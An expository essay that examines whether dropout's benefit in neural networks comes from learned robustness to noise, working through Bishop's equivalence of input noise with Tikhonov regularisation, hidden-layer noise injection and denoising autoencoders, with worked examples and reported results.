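# Whether dropout's benefit is learned robustness to noise, and what the results equating noise with regularisation show

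## What dropout does and what the question asks

Dropout is a technique for training artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current image-recognition and language software. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and all the units stay on after training. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). It often makes a network more accurate on data it was not trained on. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) notes that practitioners still use dropout in large language and vision models, but that the original intuitions about its success "remain hypothetical". Another explanation is that a network trained with dropout learns to withstand noise.

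### Networks, training and overfitting

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image into a probability for each of the ten digits. It does this through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. One common choice, the rectified linear function, returns the total when it is positive and zero otherwise. The function's output is the unit's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Training changes only the weights and constants. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, trained a network with more than 65 million of them on 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

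Training starts from random weights and then adjusts them repeatedly, a procedure that Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) explain for beginners in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, for example as the squared difference averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss shows how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. Each step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets the size of the move. To save computation, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, so ordinary training is partly random even without dropout.

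A low loss on the training examples is not the real aim, though. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that when labelled data are scarce, a large enough network can fit its training set almost perfectly with many different settings of the weights, and that almost all of those settings do worse on new data. This is overfitting. Measures against it go by the name of regularisation, and the classical kind adds a penalty to the loss. With the common L2 penalty, training minimises

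loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

where λ is a number that the researcher picks. Large weights now raise the total, so training settles for a slightly worse fit with smaller weights. *Machine learning for radiative hydrodynamics in astrophysics* (2026) lists such penalties and dropout next to each other as remedies for overfitting. Whether dropout is itself a penalty in disguise is part of the dispute.

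### One dropout step

Dropout changes only the training step. For each training example, the computer draws a new mask, a random pattern of ones and zeros with one entry per unit. Each entry is independently one with the keep probability p and zero with the drop rate 1 − p. The computer multiplies the activations by the mask, so units with a zero contribute nothing, and the remaining units form a subnetwork. The loss compares the subnetwork's output with the right answer, and the gradient step adjusts only the subnetwork's weights. Subnetworks share weights, so an adjustment under one mask carries over to every other subnetwork that contains the adjusted weights. A network with n units has 2ⁿ subnetworks, and the vast majority of them never receive a training step.

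At test time all units are on, so each layer would send more to the next than it did on average in training. Weight scaling corrects for this, either by multiplying the outgoing weights at test time by p, the probability of keeping a unit, or by dividing the surviving activations by p during training and leaving the test network unchanged.

A small example shows how this affects the loss. Suppose two hidden units have activations 1 and 2 on a training example, an output unit adds them with weights of 1, and the correct output is 3. The full network is correct, so ordinary training would leave its weights unchanged. With dropout at p = 0.5 and surviving activations doubled, there are four equally likely masks.

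| Units left on | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| both | 6 | 9 |
| only the unit with activation 1 | 2 | 1 |
| only the unit with activation 2 | 4 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 9 |

The average output is 3, the same as the full network's, but the average squared error, which is the averaged loss, is 5. The ordinary loss is 0, so the dropout penalty, the difference between the two losses, is 5. Dropout therefore penalises even a network that already fits its data.

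No single step follows this average, however. Averaged over the four masks, the gradient for the weight on the unit with activation 1 is +2, which would make the weight smaller. But under the mask that leaves only this unit on, the output is too low, so the gradient is −4 and the step makes the weight larger. The difference between the gradient of one step and the averaged gradient, here −6, is the update noise. Dropout always produces both the penalty and the update noise, and much of the later argument is about which of them causes the benefit.

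Weight scaling itself appears to be well supported. Hinton and colleagues showed that in a classifier with a single hidden layer and p = 0.5, the full network with halved weights gives exactly the normalised geometric mean of all the subnetworks' predictions (the geometric mean of N predictions is the Nth root of their product). In deeper networks the match is only approximate. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2013) tested the approximation on networks with 20 hidden units, small enough to run all 2²⁰ (about a million) subnetworks. It found no significant difference in test error between the true geometric mean and the scaled network on seven two-class tasks. In a larger network for recognising digits, Srivastava and colleagues had to average about 50 random subnetworks to do as well as the scaled network.

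The first results on dropout's benefit came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The best published standard network that used no extra tricks made 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 by dropping half of the hidden units, and to about 110 by also dropping a fifth of the pixels. Not all of this gain came from dropout, because they also capped the size of each unit's incoming weights. Srivastava and colleagues later separated the two effects on one fixed network, which had 1.35% error with the cap alone and 1.05% with the cap and dropout. The gain varies considerably between tasks. Error fell from 43.48% to 37.20% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, but only from 31.05% to 29.62% on a set of newswire articles. With just 100 or 500 training digits, dropout gave no improvement.

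### The explanations on offer

Hinton and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that dropout prevents co-adaptation, in which units are useful only when particular other units are present. In ordinary training, each weight changes in response to what all the other units are doing, so one unit can learn to correct another's mistakes. These corrections may work on the training data but fail on new data. Under dropout, any other unit may be missing, so each unit has to be useful in many different combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compared this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each have a better chance of working in changed conditions than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

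The other explanation is model averaging. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks nearly always improves on a single network, but training them all takes a lot of computation. Dropout trains an enormous set of subnetworks with little more computation than one network needs, and weight scaling then approximates their average in a single pass. Hinton and colleagues added a guarantee: for squared error with linear outputs, the scaled network always does better than its subnetworks do on average, provided they disagree at all. In the toy case, the scaled network has an error of 0 and the subnetworks average 5. This is the same 5 that appeared above as a penalty, so the same quantity can be interpreted as the harm from noise or the benefit of averaging. The guarantee compares the scaled network only with its own subnetworks, not with a network trained without dropout, which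 is the comparison that matters in practice.

Dropout's averaging may not work like ordinary model averaging. Warde-Farley and colleagues compared dropout with bagging, a standard method that trains separate models on random resamplings of the data and averages their predictions. They warned that much of what people know about bagging may not apply to dropout, because dropout's subnetworks share weights and most are never trained.

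The noise-robustness account comes from the same literature. Srivastava and colleagues wrote that dropout can be seen as adding noise to the hidden units, and presented it as an extension of denoising autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted copy. On this view, a network that still gives the right answer with half its units missing is less brittle in general, and so copes better with unfamiliar data. That last step needs an argument, because a network could in principle withstand dropout by keeping many copies of each hidden unit, which would make it more robust without improving its features. Srivastava and colleagues thought this a poor solution, just as sending the same message many times is a poor way to use a noisy line. If they are right, useful robustness comes from units that do different things.

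A fourth candidate is the noise in the weight updates. Srivastava and colleagues reported that dropout networks take two to three times as long to train because the updates are noisy. They added that this randomness "likely" prevents overfitting, but did not pursue the idea. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, made it a separate hypothesis that the update noise has a regularising effect beyond any in the averaged loss.

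These accounts are compatible, and teaching material often presents several together. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) says that units learn to work with many random subsets of other units, that dropout approximates model averaging, and that it acts as a form of data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples). It does not rank these explanations. That is reasonable for a textbook, but choosing between them requires cases where they predict different things.

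### The question and its three claims

Warde-Farley and colleagues looked for such a case. Denoising autoencoders rest on the idea that training with noise makes a model robust, and earlier work had tied noise to penalties on the loss. So they asked whether dropout can be "wholly characterized in terms of learned noise robustness", or whether the model-averaging view still adds something. The noise-robustness account, as people use it, contains at least three claims, which run from the boldest to the most modest about what the noise does by itself.

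The first claim is that the noise is enough to produce dropout's benefit. If so, any training procedure that applies dropout's masks and still fits the data should gain about as much as dropout does.

Claim 2 is that dropout helps by training the network to answer correctly under the noise, which pushes each subnetwork towards the right answer on its own.

Claim 3: Training under the noise amounts to something simpler, either a fixed penalty on the loss or noise on the inputs.

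Claim 1 would lose support if a procedure with exactly the same masks but a different objective brought no gain over ordinary training. Warde-Farley and colleagues designed dropout boosting to test this. It uses dropout's masks but optimises the prediction of the whole ensemble. They sensibly required any such procedure to reduce the training error and do at least as well as ordinary training, because otherwise its failure would show only that the algorithm was bad. A negative result would not count against claim 2, because dropout boosting, unlike dropout, does not require the subnetworks to be right individually.

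Claim 2 is harder to test. The averaged loss is a precise version of "answering correctly under the noise", so it would count against the claim if two procedures minimised the same averaged loss and one did clearly better on new data. One way to test this is to average several masks at every step, which reduces the update noise without changing the averaged loss. It would also count against claim 2 if networks that withstand the masks equally well differed widely on new data. Separating claim 2 from the model-averaging view is more difficult. Training the members of an ensemble would also push each subnetwork towards the right answer, so the two views share a training objective but differ on why it helps. Warde-Farley and colleagues left open whether the vast ensemble or the versatility of the individual units matters more.

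Claim 3 is that dropout is equivalent to a penalty, so it fails wherever the equivalence does. The penalty might perform worse than dropout when researchers train networks with each, or the proof might need conditions that dropout violates, such as small noise or a network without hidden layers. For linear regression, Srivastava and colleagues found an exact equivalent, a modified L2 penalty whose strength on each weight depends on the data, but they saw no obvious way to get one for more complicated models. The search continues with *Explicit Dropout* (2026), subtitled "Deterministic Regularization for Transformer Architectures", transformers being the type of network behind current language models. On MNIST, a plain L2 penalty gave 1.62% error, against 1.25% for the same penalty with dropout added, but this isn't a fair test of claim 3 because the proposed equivalent depends on the data.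 Even if claim 3 held exactly, it would only identify the loss that dropout minimises. In the toy case, one can write out the penalty in full and still interpret it as a gain from averaging.

### Noise on the inputs and noise on the hidden units

The best-known result of this type is Bishop's *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995), though it is easy to read too much into the title. Bishop showed that adding noise to the input data works, during training, like adding a term to the loss built from the first derivatives of the network's output. This term penalises steep responses to small changes in the input. For squared error, it belongs to the family of generalised Tikhonov regularisers.

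Dropout acts mostly on a network's hidden units. In the 2012 experiments it removed half of them but only a fifth of the input pixels. The textbook chapter *Dropout*, in Dive into Deep Learning, introduces dropout as Bishop's idea applied to a network's internal layers, but notes that this link is the textbook's own narrative and that the original paper justified dropout as a way to reduce co-adaptation.

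The difference matters for claim 3. A digit with a few pixels missing is still recognisably that digit, so it makes sense to ask for the same answer. But a hidden layer with half its units removed may be a pattern that no image could produce. In *Dropout as data augmentation*, Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015) searched for altered inputs that would reproduce a masked hidden layer, and argued that in a network with several hidden layers a single altered input is unlikely to match the masks in all of them at once. Dropout's noise is also large. Srivastava and colleagues noted that denoising autoencoders typically work best with about 5% noise, while dropout often did best with 20% on the inputs and 50% on the hidden units. The size of the disturbance also changes during training, because a mask removes a hidden unit's output, which depends on the weights below it, whereas random noise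 added to the pixels can stay the same size throughout.

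## Theory: noise added to the inputs as a penalty on sensitivity

Claim 3, that training under noise amounts to something simpler, rests mostly on Bishop's 1995 result. The proof for squared error is short, but some steps require conditions that dropout may not meet.

### Bishop's expansion, step by step

Take a network with one input x and one output f(x), and let t be the right answer. The loss is ½(f(x) − t)². Before each training step, add to x a random number ξ with mean 0 and variance σ². If ξ is small, a Taylor series gives the output at the shifted input:

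f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ f′(x) + ½ ξ² f″(x).

Here f′ is the slope of the output and f″ its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Putting this into the loss, and keeping terms up to ξ², gives

½(f − t)² + ξ (f − t) f′ + ½ ξ² [(f′)² + (f − t) f″].

Now average over the noise. Since ξ averages to zero, the middle term disappears, and ξ² averages to σ²:

averaged loss ≈ ½(f − t)² + ½σ² (f′)² + ½σ² (f − t) f″.

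The noise adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The slope term, ½σ² (f′)², is never negative and grows as the output responds more steeply to the input, so it penalises sensitivity. The curvature term, ½σ² (f − t) f″, can have either sign, because noise on a curved function shifts the average output by about ½σ² f″, either towards the target or away from it. With many inputs and outputs, and noise that is independent between inputs, the same terms add up over every pair of input and output. Bishop credited this form to an earlier paper by Webb.

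### A worked example

The function f(x) = x² is simple enough that the averaged loss under Gaussian noise can be calculated exactly. At x = 1, the output is 1 and the slope and curvature are both 2. If the target t is 1, the ordinary loss is 0 and the averaged loss is 2σ² + 1.5σ⁴. The slope term gives 2σ², and the curvature term is zero because the output equals the target.

| Target t | σ | Exact rise in the loss | Slope term | Curvature term |
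|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.02015 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.03015 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.01985 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

At σ = 0.1 the approximation for t = 1 is off by less than 1%, but at σ = 1 it underestimates the rise in loss by 43%. For t = 0 the output is too high and noise raises its average further, so the curvature term supplies a third of the correction. A penalty on slopes alone would miss that third however small the noise. For t = 5 the output is too low, and noise lowers the loss by raising the average output. Noise is therefore guaranteed to act as a penalty only if something removes the curvature term.

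### When the curvature term drops out

Bishop had practical reasons to remove the second-derivative term. Second derivatives take a lot of computation, and the term can go negative without limit, which makes it unsuitable for minimisation.

The argument concerns the network that minimises the averaged loss. Without noise, a network flexible enough to represent any function minimises squared error by returning the average of the targets that occur with each x. Small noise moves this solution by an amount of order σ², so the average of f − t at each x is also of order σ². The curvature term already has a factor of σ², so the whole term is of order σ⁴, the same order as terms already left out of the expansion.

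Individual predictions can still be wrong. Suppose that in the example the target at x = 1 is 0 half of the time and 2 the other half. The best output is 1, which is always off by 1. The curvature terms for the two targets are +σ² and −σ², so they cancel on average and leave the slope term, 2σ².

This leaves the ordinary loss plus ½σ² times the sum of squared slopes, averaged over the data. Classical Tikhonov regularisers for a function of one variable add up its squared derivatives, with a weight that can vary along x. Bishop's penalty is a generalised Tikhonov regulariser whose weight is the density of the data, so it penalises steepness where there are data and has no effect elsewhere.

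Bishop derived these results in the limit of large data sets. In a finite training set, most inputs occur once, so the average target at each is just its single target. By Bishop's argument, the curvature term then vanishes only where the network fits the example, and *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) states the condition this way. This is slightly awkward for a theory of regularisation, because a network that fits every label when some are wrong has overfitted. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds that the term also vanishes if the network is close to linear in the directions of the noise. Otherwise, the approximation that leaves out the term improves as training converges.

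Bishop also pointed out that the penalties with and without the curvature term are in general different functions. They share a minimiser up to the stated order in σ, so the theorem describes the result of training that reaches the minimum, but not the path training takes to get there or the result of a run that stops early.

For classification with the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer), the same steps give a penalty proportional to the squared slope of the predicted probability y, divided by y(1 − y). Bishop noted that this is no longer the standard Tikhonov form. In terms of the total input to the output unit, which a sigmoid function turns into y, the penalty is proportional to the squared slope of that total times y(1 − y). Since y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and about 0.01 when y is 0.99 or 0.01, confident predictions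 are hardly penalised.

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, object to the common practice of dropping the curvature term, and name Bishop among those who do it. They study small changes to the weights rather than the inputs, for which the second derivatives of the loss split into the same two parts. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Without the penalty, networks with the smooth activation function GELU and networks with the rectified linear function both had 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet photographs. As the penalty grew to a strength of 0.1, the GELU networks improved and the rectified linear ones got worse. They traced the difference to the curvature part, which GELU networks have and which is computed as largely zero for rectified linear ones. They also found that weight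 noise penalises both parts and that the curvature part has a significant influence on accuracy. Bishop's theorem concerns input noise at the minimum, so these results don't refute it, but they make it risky to assume that the neglected term is harmless throughout training.

The pointwise expansion can also fail for rectified linear networks. Their output is made of straight pieces, so the curvature is zero everywhere except at the kinks, and the expansion does not account for a kink nearby. Take f(x) = max(0, x) at a point just below zero, with target 0. Slope and curvature are both zero, so the formula gives no penalty. But Gaussian noise pushes the input over the kink almost half of the time, and the averaged loss is about σ²/4. For these networks, the expansion requires noise that is small compared with the distance to the nearest kink.

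### Noise that is not small

Some of the work on input noise does not need a Taylor series. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, showed that, on average, the network trains towards the true target function blurred by the noise distribution. For many kinds of noise, this is roughly a smoothing penalty. They also noted that the network needs many more samples before the noise averages out. Until then, noise in the updates adds to the effect of the averaged loss.

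Koistinen and Holmstrom's *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise* linked noisy training to kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the training targets, giving nearby examples more weight. For squared error and a network that can represent any function, the match is exact at every noise level. The best output at a noisy input z is the average of the training targets, each weighted by how likely noise was to turn its input into z.

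The effect is visible with just two training examples, x = 0 with target 0 and x = 1 with target 1, when Gaussian noise is added to the inputs. With σ = 0.1, the best output at x = 0 is almost 0, and the function is flat around both examples and climbs in between, as expected from a slope penalty. With σ = 1, the best output at x = 0 is about 0.38, because a noisy input near 0 may well have come from the other example, so large noise reduces accuracy on the training examples themselves.

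Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, treated Gaussian noise as a heat kernel, the formula for how heat spreads from a point. In their approach, the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the whole network is. A gentle slope at the training points is not enough, as the kink example also suggests.

Large noise can still be equivalent to a penalty, but on a modified network. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) studied a two-layer network whose first layer has fixed random weights. They found that training on many noisy copies of each example is equivalent to training on clean inputs with a weighted L2 penalty and a changed activation function. In their simulations, 180 noisy copies per example came close to the predicted limit. The derivation relies on a conjecture that they checked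 by simulation, and on a first layer that doesn't learn. They left dropout to future work, although their experiments suggested that it generalises about as well as Gaussian noise.

### Training with the noise and with the penalty

If the theorem describes practice, a network trained with the penalty should behave like one trained with the noise. In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, An (1996) derived the objectives for noise added in several places. Input noise gave penalties that An called "related to, but distinct from" the usual regularisers. Weak noise on the network's output only added a constant to the objective, so it could not help. In simulations, input noise improved performance on new data in both a regression and a classification problem, whereas weight noise helped only in classification. The location of the noise clearly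 matters, so a result about inputs may not apply to hidden units.

*Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) directly compares input noise with an explicit penalty on the squared slopes. On MNIST, the plain network made 1.82% errors, against 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with the penalty. The last two results differ by two test digits. On USPS, a smaller set of digits, both methods gave 4.85%, against 5.74% for the plain network. The best noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on pixels that range from 0 to 1. Bishop's approximation should be good for noise of this size, and here it evidently was.

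However, combining noise with the slope penalty did better than either alone, with error rates of 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS. If input noise acted only as a slope penalty, adding it to a well-tuned slope penalty should help little. The gain on MNIST is only about a dozen digits, and the table gives no spread across runs, but the combination did better on all three data sets tested.

Rifai and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect more from the combination. They worried about the curvature term, because a network that overshoots or undershoots on average can lower its loss by becoming more curved. They therefore proposed computing the slope penalty at noisy inputs. This adds a penalty on the squared curvature with a strength proportional to σ², whereas ordinary input noise produces one proportional only to σ⁴. The added penalty matters because a function can have zero slope at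 a training example and still rise steeply right beside it.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, moved the analysis into the hidden layers. They added independent Gaussian noise to the input and to every hidden layer, and split the rise in the averaged loss into a main penalty and a remainder. For squared error the main penalty is

½ × the sum over layers of (noise variance in the layer) × (squared slopes of the output with respect to that layer's activations).

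The main penalty is Bishop's slope term, applied once for each layer. The remainder holds everything else, including the curvature effects. Camuto and colleagues measured the remainder by averaging 1,000 noise draws in networks with six layers of 256 units, using photographs and house prices as data. The main penalty was larger than the remainder at the random starting weights, for every batch and for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and it stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. They also trained networks on images of house numbers with the penalty instead of noise, at a variance of 0.1, and the test loss followed almost the same course as with noise.

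This is good evidence that a sensitivity penalty can stand in for additive Gaussian noise in hidden layers. The evidence is weaker for large noise, because wide networks behave almost linearly early in training, as Camuto and colleagues noted, and the comparison of full training runs used the small variance. The remainder could also be substantial even if it is smaller than the penalty.

Their analysis also shows that the noise favours smooth functions. The penalty discourages steep slopes, which go with high frequencies, meaning rapid wiggles in the output. The effect is strongest near the output because, by the chain rule, the slope from one layer to the next enters the penalty of every earlier layer, so later layers are penalised more often. In a test on sums of sine waves, networks with noise learned lower frequencies than networks without it.

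*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) compared world models, which are networks that predict how a scene changes after an action, trained with and without Gaussian noise on their images. In every task, the noise-trained model was less sensitive to small input changes, whether sensitivity was measured with actual small changes or with derivatives, and this is what the formula predicts. The noise-robustness account of dropout also requires that lower sensitivity is what makes such models more accurate on new data, and the result does not establish this.

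### The direction and the size of the noise

The standard derivation uses noise of the same size in every direction, and two recent studies worked out the different penalties that other noise gives. Jacobsen and colleagues noted that real data often lie near a curved surface in a much larger space, so random noise mostly points off the surface and produces inputs that could never occur. Keeping only the part of the noise that runs along the surface penalises only slopes along it. They tested this on surfaces in three dimensions, with 200 training points for most of them. On the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up into a spiral, ordinary Gaussian noise did not change the error. Noise projected along the sheet cut the error to 0.62 of its level without noise, and noise that followed the sheet's curve cut it to 0.47. On an onion-ring shape, no kind of noise helped. The equivalence with a penalty holds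 to the same order in all of these cases, so it isn't enough to predict whether the noise will be useful.

Ballyk and colleagues applied the same idea to brain recordings. They rescaled the disturbances that heartbeats and eye movements leave in the signal and mixed them back into the training data. To leading order, this penalises sensitivity in the directions in which those disturbances vary most. Accuracy at recognising imagined digits rose by 4.7 percentage points, to 77.6%. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) extends the expansion to impulse noise, which overwrites random pixels and is thus closer to a dropout mask. It keeps both a slope and a curvature term, and each pixel's contrast sets the strength of the slope penalty. It also attributes features that withstand high levels of noise to this training, but a second-order expansion is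 not guaranteed to be accurate at those levels.

Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*, give the clearest example of what happens when the noise is no longer small. LoRA adapts a large network by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. They used LoRA to adapt an image-generating model to clean microscope slides of tissue, so that its reconstruction error would expose air bubbles, folds and pen marks. The model has a side input that normally carries information about the image, and they fed it fresh Gaussian noise at every training step. The gap between the scores of flawed and clean patches grew from 1.34 to about 1.76 standard deviations.

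Moutselos and Maglogiannis then varied the noise. The gap was 1.81 at half the original standard deviation, 1.71 to 1.78 at the original, 1.73 at twice and 1.82 at four times. These differences are smaller than the variation between random seeds, which was 0.126. Bishop's penalty, however, grows with the square of the standard deviation, so it should have been 64 times stronger at the highest setting than at the lowest. Moutselos and Maglogiannis use the expansion to explain their other results, but they acknowledge that it does not explain this plateau.

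Even the weakest noise may have taught the model to ignore the side input. Once the slopes are near zero, more noise changes nothing, so the penalty account would still hold in a rough form. Alternatively, the benefit may never have depended on the size of a penalty. The data fit both explanations. A control run applied dropout to the LoRA matrices at a drop rate of 0.1, with no noise on the side input. It gave 1.23, no better than the baseline, so noise on the matrices did not substitute for noise on the side input, though the control tested only one drop rate.

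### From small input noise to dropout

Dropout's noise can be described in the same terms. When surviving activations are divided by p, a unit with activation h outputs h/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average output is h, and the standard deviation is h × √((1 − p)/p). At p = 0.5 the standard deviation equals h, so the noise is as large as the signal. At p = 0.8 it is half of h. For a standard deviation of a tenth of h, the level at which the worked example was accurate to within 1%, p would have to be about 0.99.

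If a dropout mask with p = 0.5 replaces the Gaussian noise in the example, the input 1 becomes either 0 or 2, the output x² becomes 0 or 4, and with t = 1 the average loss is 2.5. The slope term gives 2, which is 20% too low. With Gaussian noise of the same variance it was 43% too low, so the error depends on the type of noise as well as its size. The slope term would be exact if f were a straight line, which is why linear regression with dropout has an exact penalty.

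The small-noise formula can reasonably be defended here because a unit in the next layer adds up many masked activations, and their independent noises partly cancel. If 100 units contribute equally and with the same sign, the noise in their total is a tenth of the total at p = 0.5. But weights usually have both signs, so the contributions can cancel without reducing the noise, which may then exceed the total. The relative size of the noise therefore depends on the trained network and cannot be determined in advance from the theorem.

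Dropout's noise is also proportional to the activation, unlike additive noise of fixed size. Suppose a network with rectified linear units makes one hidden layer's activations ten times larger and the outgoing weights ten times smaller. Its output stays the same, but additive noise in that layer now raises the averaged loss by only a hundredth as much, so rescaling can shrink the penalty. Dropout's noise grows with the activations, so rescaling leaves its penalty unchanged.

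Camuto and colleagues noted that their formula extends to noise of this kind if the fixed variance is replaced with one proportional to the squared activation. For masks, the main penalty under squared error would then be ½ × (1 − p)/p × the sum of h² × (slope with respect to h)². However, they measured the remainder with additive Gaussian noise, so their results do not show how much this expression leaves out when dropout removes half of the units.

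## Theory: denoising autoencoders

Srivastava and colleagues presented dropout as an extension of denoising autoencoders, so the noise-robustness explanation depends partly on what those networks learn. An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input x into a hidden layer h, and a decoder, which turns h into a reconstruction r(x). Training needs no labels and reduces the reconstruction error, usually the squared difference between r(x) and x. Researchers then typically keep the encoder and build a classifier on top of it.

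A low reconstruction error may not show that an autoencoder has learned useful features, because a network whose hidden layer is at least as large as the input can copy the input. The traditional remedy is a narrow hidden layer. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) instead trained the network to reconstruct the original input from a corrupted copy.

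### Training on damaged inputs

Each time a training example comes up, the training procedure sets a fixed fraction of its values, chosen at random, to zero and passes the damaged input through the network. The loss compares the reconstruction with the original. Copying the input no longer works, because some of the values are missing. This is the same as applying dropout to the inputs, except that the number of zeros is fixed and the remaining values are not rescaled.

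Vincent and colleagues wanted a hidden layer that stays almost the same when part of the input is missing. They reasoned that the useful structure in an image consists of dependencies among many pixels, so some of the pixels should be enough to recover it, much as people recognise a half-hidden object. In their conclusion, they describe the goal as representations "robust to small irrelevant changes in input".

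To build a deep network, they trained one denoising autoencoder, fed clean inputs through its encoder, trained a second on the resulting activations, and so on. Then they added an output layer and trained the whole network on labelled data without noise. Dropout would add its noise during this last stage.

*Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to Gaussian noise and to salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random pixels to their lowest or highest value. The paper also considers inputs that come in identical pairs. If only one value is missing, the network can copy the other value in the pair and learn nothing else. If a large fraction is missing, it can't rely on any one other value. This is close to the co-adaptation argument for dropout, with pixels in place of hidden units.

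### When denoising is a penalty

When independent noise of any variance is added to the inputs of a linear autoencoder, the loss averaged over the noise exactly equals the clean loss plus an L2 penalty on the product of the encoder's and decoder's weight matrices. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) gives this result and credits it to Pretorius and colleagues (2018).

Suppose the data vary a lot in one direction, with variance 1, and little in another, with variance 0.01, and the noise has variance 0.1 in both. A linear autoencoder multiplies each direction by some factor a. For a direction with data variance v, the averaged loss is

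(1 − a)² v + 0.1 a²,

which is lowest at a = v/(v + 0.1). That gives 0.91 for the first direction and 0.09 for the second. The penalty is the same in both directions, but flattening the first would ruin the reconstruction and flattening the second costs almost nothing. So the network keeps the variation that the data have and suppresses the rest.

For non-linear networks the equivalence needs small noise. Alain and Bengio (2014), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution*, showed that with Gaussian noise of variance σ² the averaged loss is approximately

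‖r(x) − x‖² + σ² × (sum of squared slopes of r),

averaged over the data. This is Bishop's slope term, without the factor ½ because the loss has none. The awkward condition on the curvature term is easier to meet here than in a classifier. The target is the input itself, so a flexible enough network reproduces it ever more exactly as the noise shrinks, and the error that multiplies the curvature goes to zero. A network with a narrow hidden layer can't do this in general.

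Contractive autoencoders replace the noise with a penalty on the encoder's squared slopes. In *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) penalised only the encoder because a classifier later uses only that part. Small-noise denoising penalises the slopes of the whole reconstruction, so it makes the hidden layer robust only indirectly. Rifai and colleagues noted that the encoder penalty alone would produce a useless constant, and that having to reconstruct the input prevents this.

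They compared the methods by using each one to initialise a classifier with a single hidden layer of 1,000 units, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10. They also measured the encoder's average slope before training on labels.

| Method | MNIST error (%) | MNIST slope (×10⁻⁴) | CIFAR error (%) | CIFAR slope (×10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractive penalty | 1.14 | 0.73 | 47.86 | 2.40 |
| Gaussian denoising | 1.18 | 0.86 | 54.81 | 4.94 |
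| Masking denoising | 1.57 | 7.87 | 49.03 | 4.85 |
| L2 penalty | 1.68 | 5.00 | 55.03 | 34.9 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.78 | 17.5 | 55.47 | 44.9 |

Rifai and colleagues concluded that a lower slope goes with a lower error, and overall it does. On MNIST, the contractive penalty and Gaussian denoising are nearly tied, as expected from the small-noise theory. But the exceptions involve masking, which is dropout's kind of noise. On CIFAR, masking and Gaussian noise produced almost the same slope, yet their errors differ by almost six percentage points. Gaussian noise cut the slope to a seventh of the L2 network's but lowered the error by only 0.2 points. A sensitivity penalty therefore describes Gaussian denoising fairly well on MNIST but doesn't account for the effect of masking on CIFAR.

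### What the best network computes

Vincent and colleagues had already objected in 2008 that Bishop's equivalence applies only to small additive noise, whereas their method destroys a large part of the input. They argued that the network learns to fill in the missing parts, which goes beyond learning a smooth function. The solution to the training problem supports this.

With squared error, the best output is again the weighted average from the previous section, taken over the clean inputs that could have produced the damaged one. The two-example problem in that section was already a small denoising autoencoder, because each target equalled its input. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the two examples gives a distribution with a single peak at 0.5, which is why the best output at 0 moved towards 0.5.

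Alain and Bengio turned this into a general formula. For small Gaussian noise, the best reconstruction is

r(x) ≈ x + σ² × (gradient of log p at x),

where p is the probability density of the data. The gradient of log p, known as the score, points in the direction in which the data become more probable most quickly. The difference between output and input is therefore a small step towards more probable data. In 2011 Pascal Vincent had linked denoising to score matching, a method that fits a model by matching its score to that of the data. That result holds for noise of any size, with the data density blurred by the noise, but it requires the network's output to have the form of the input plus a model's score. Alain and Bengio dropped this requirement and needed small noise instead.

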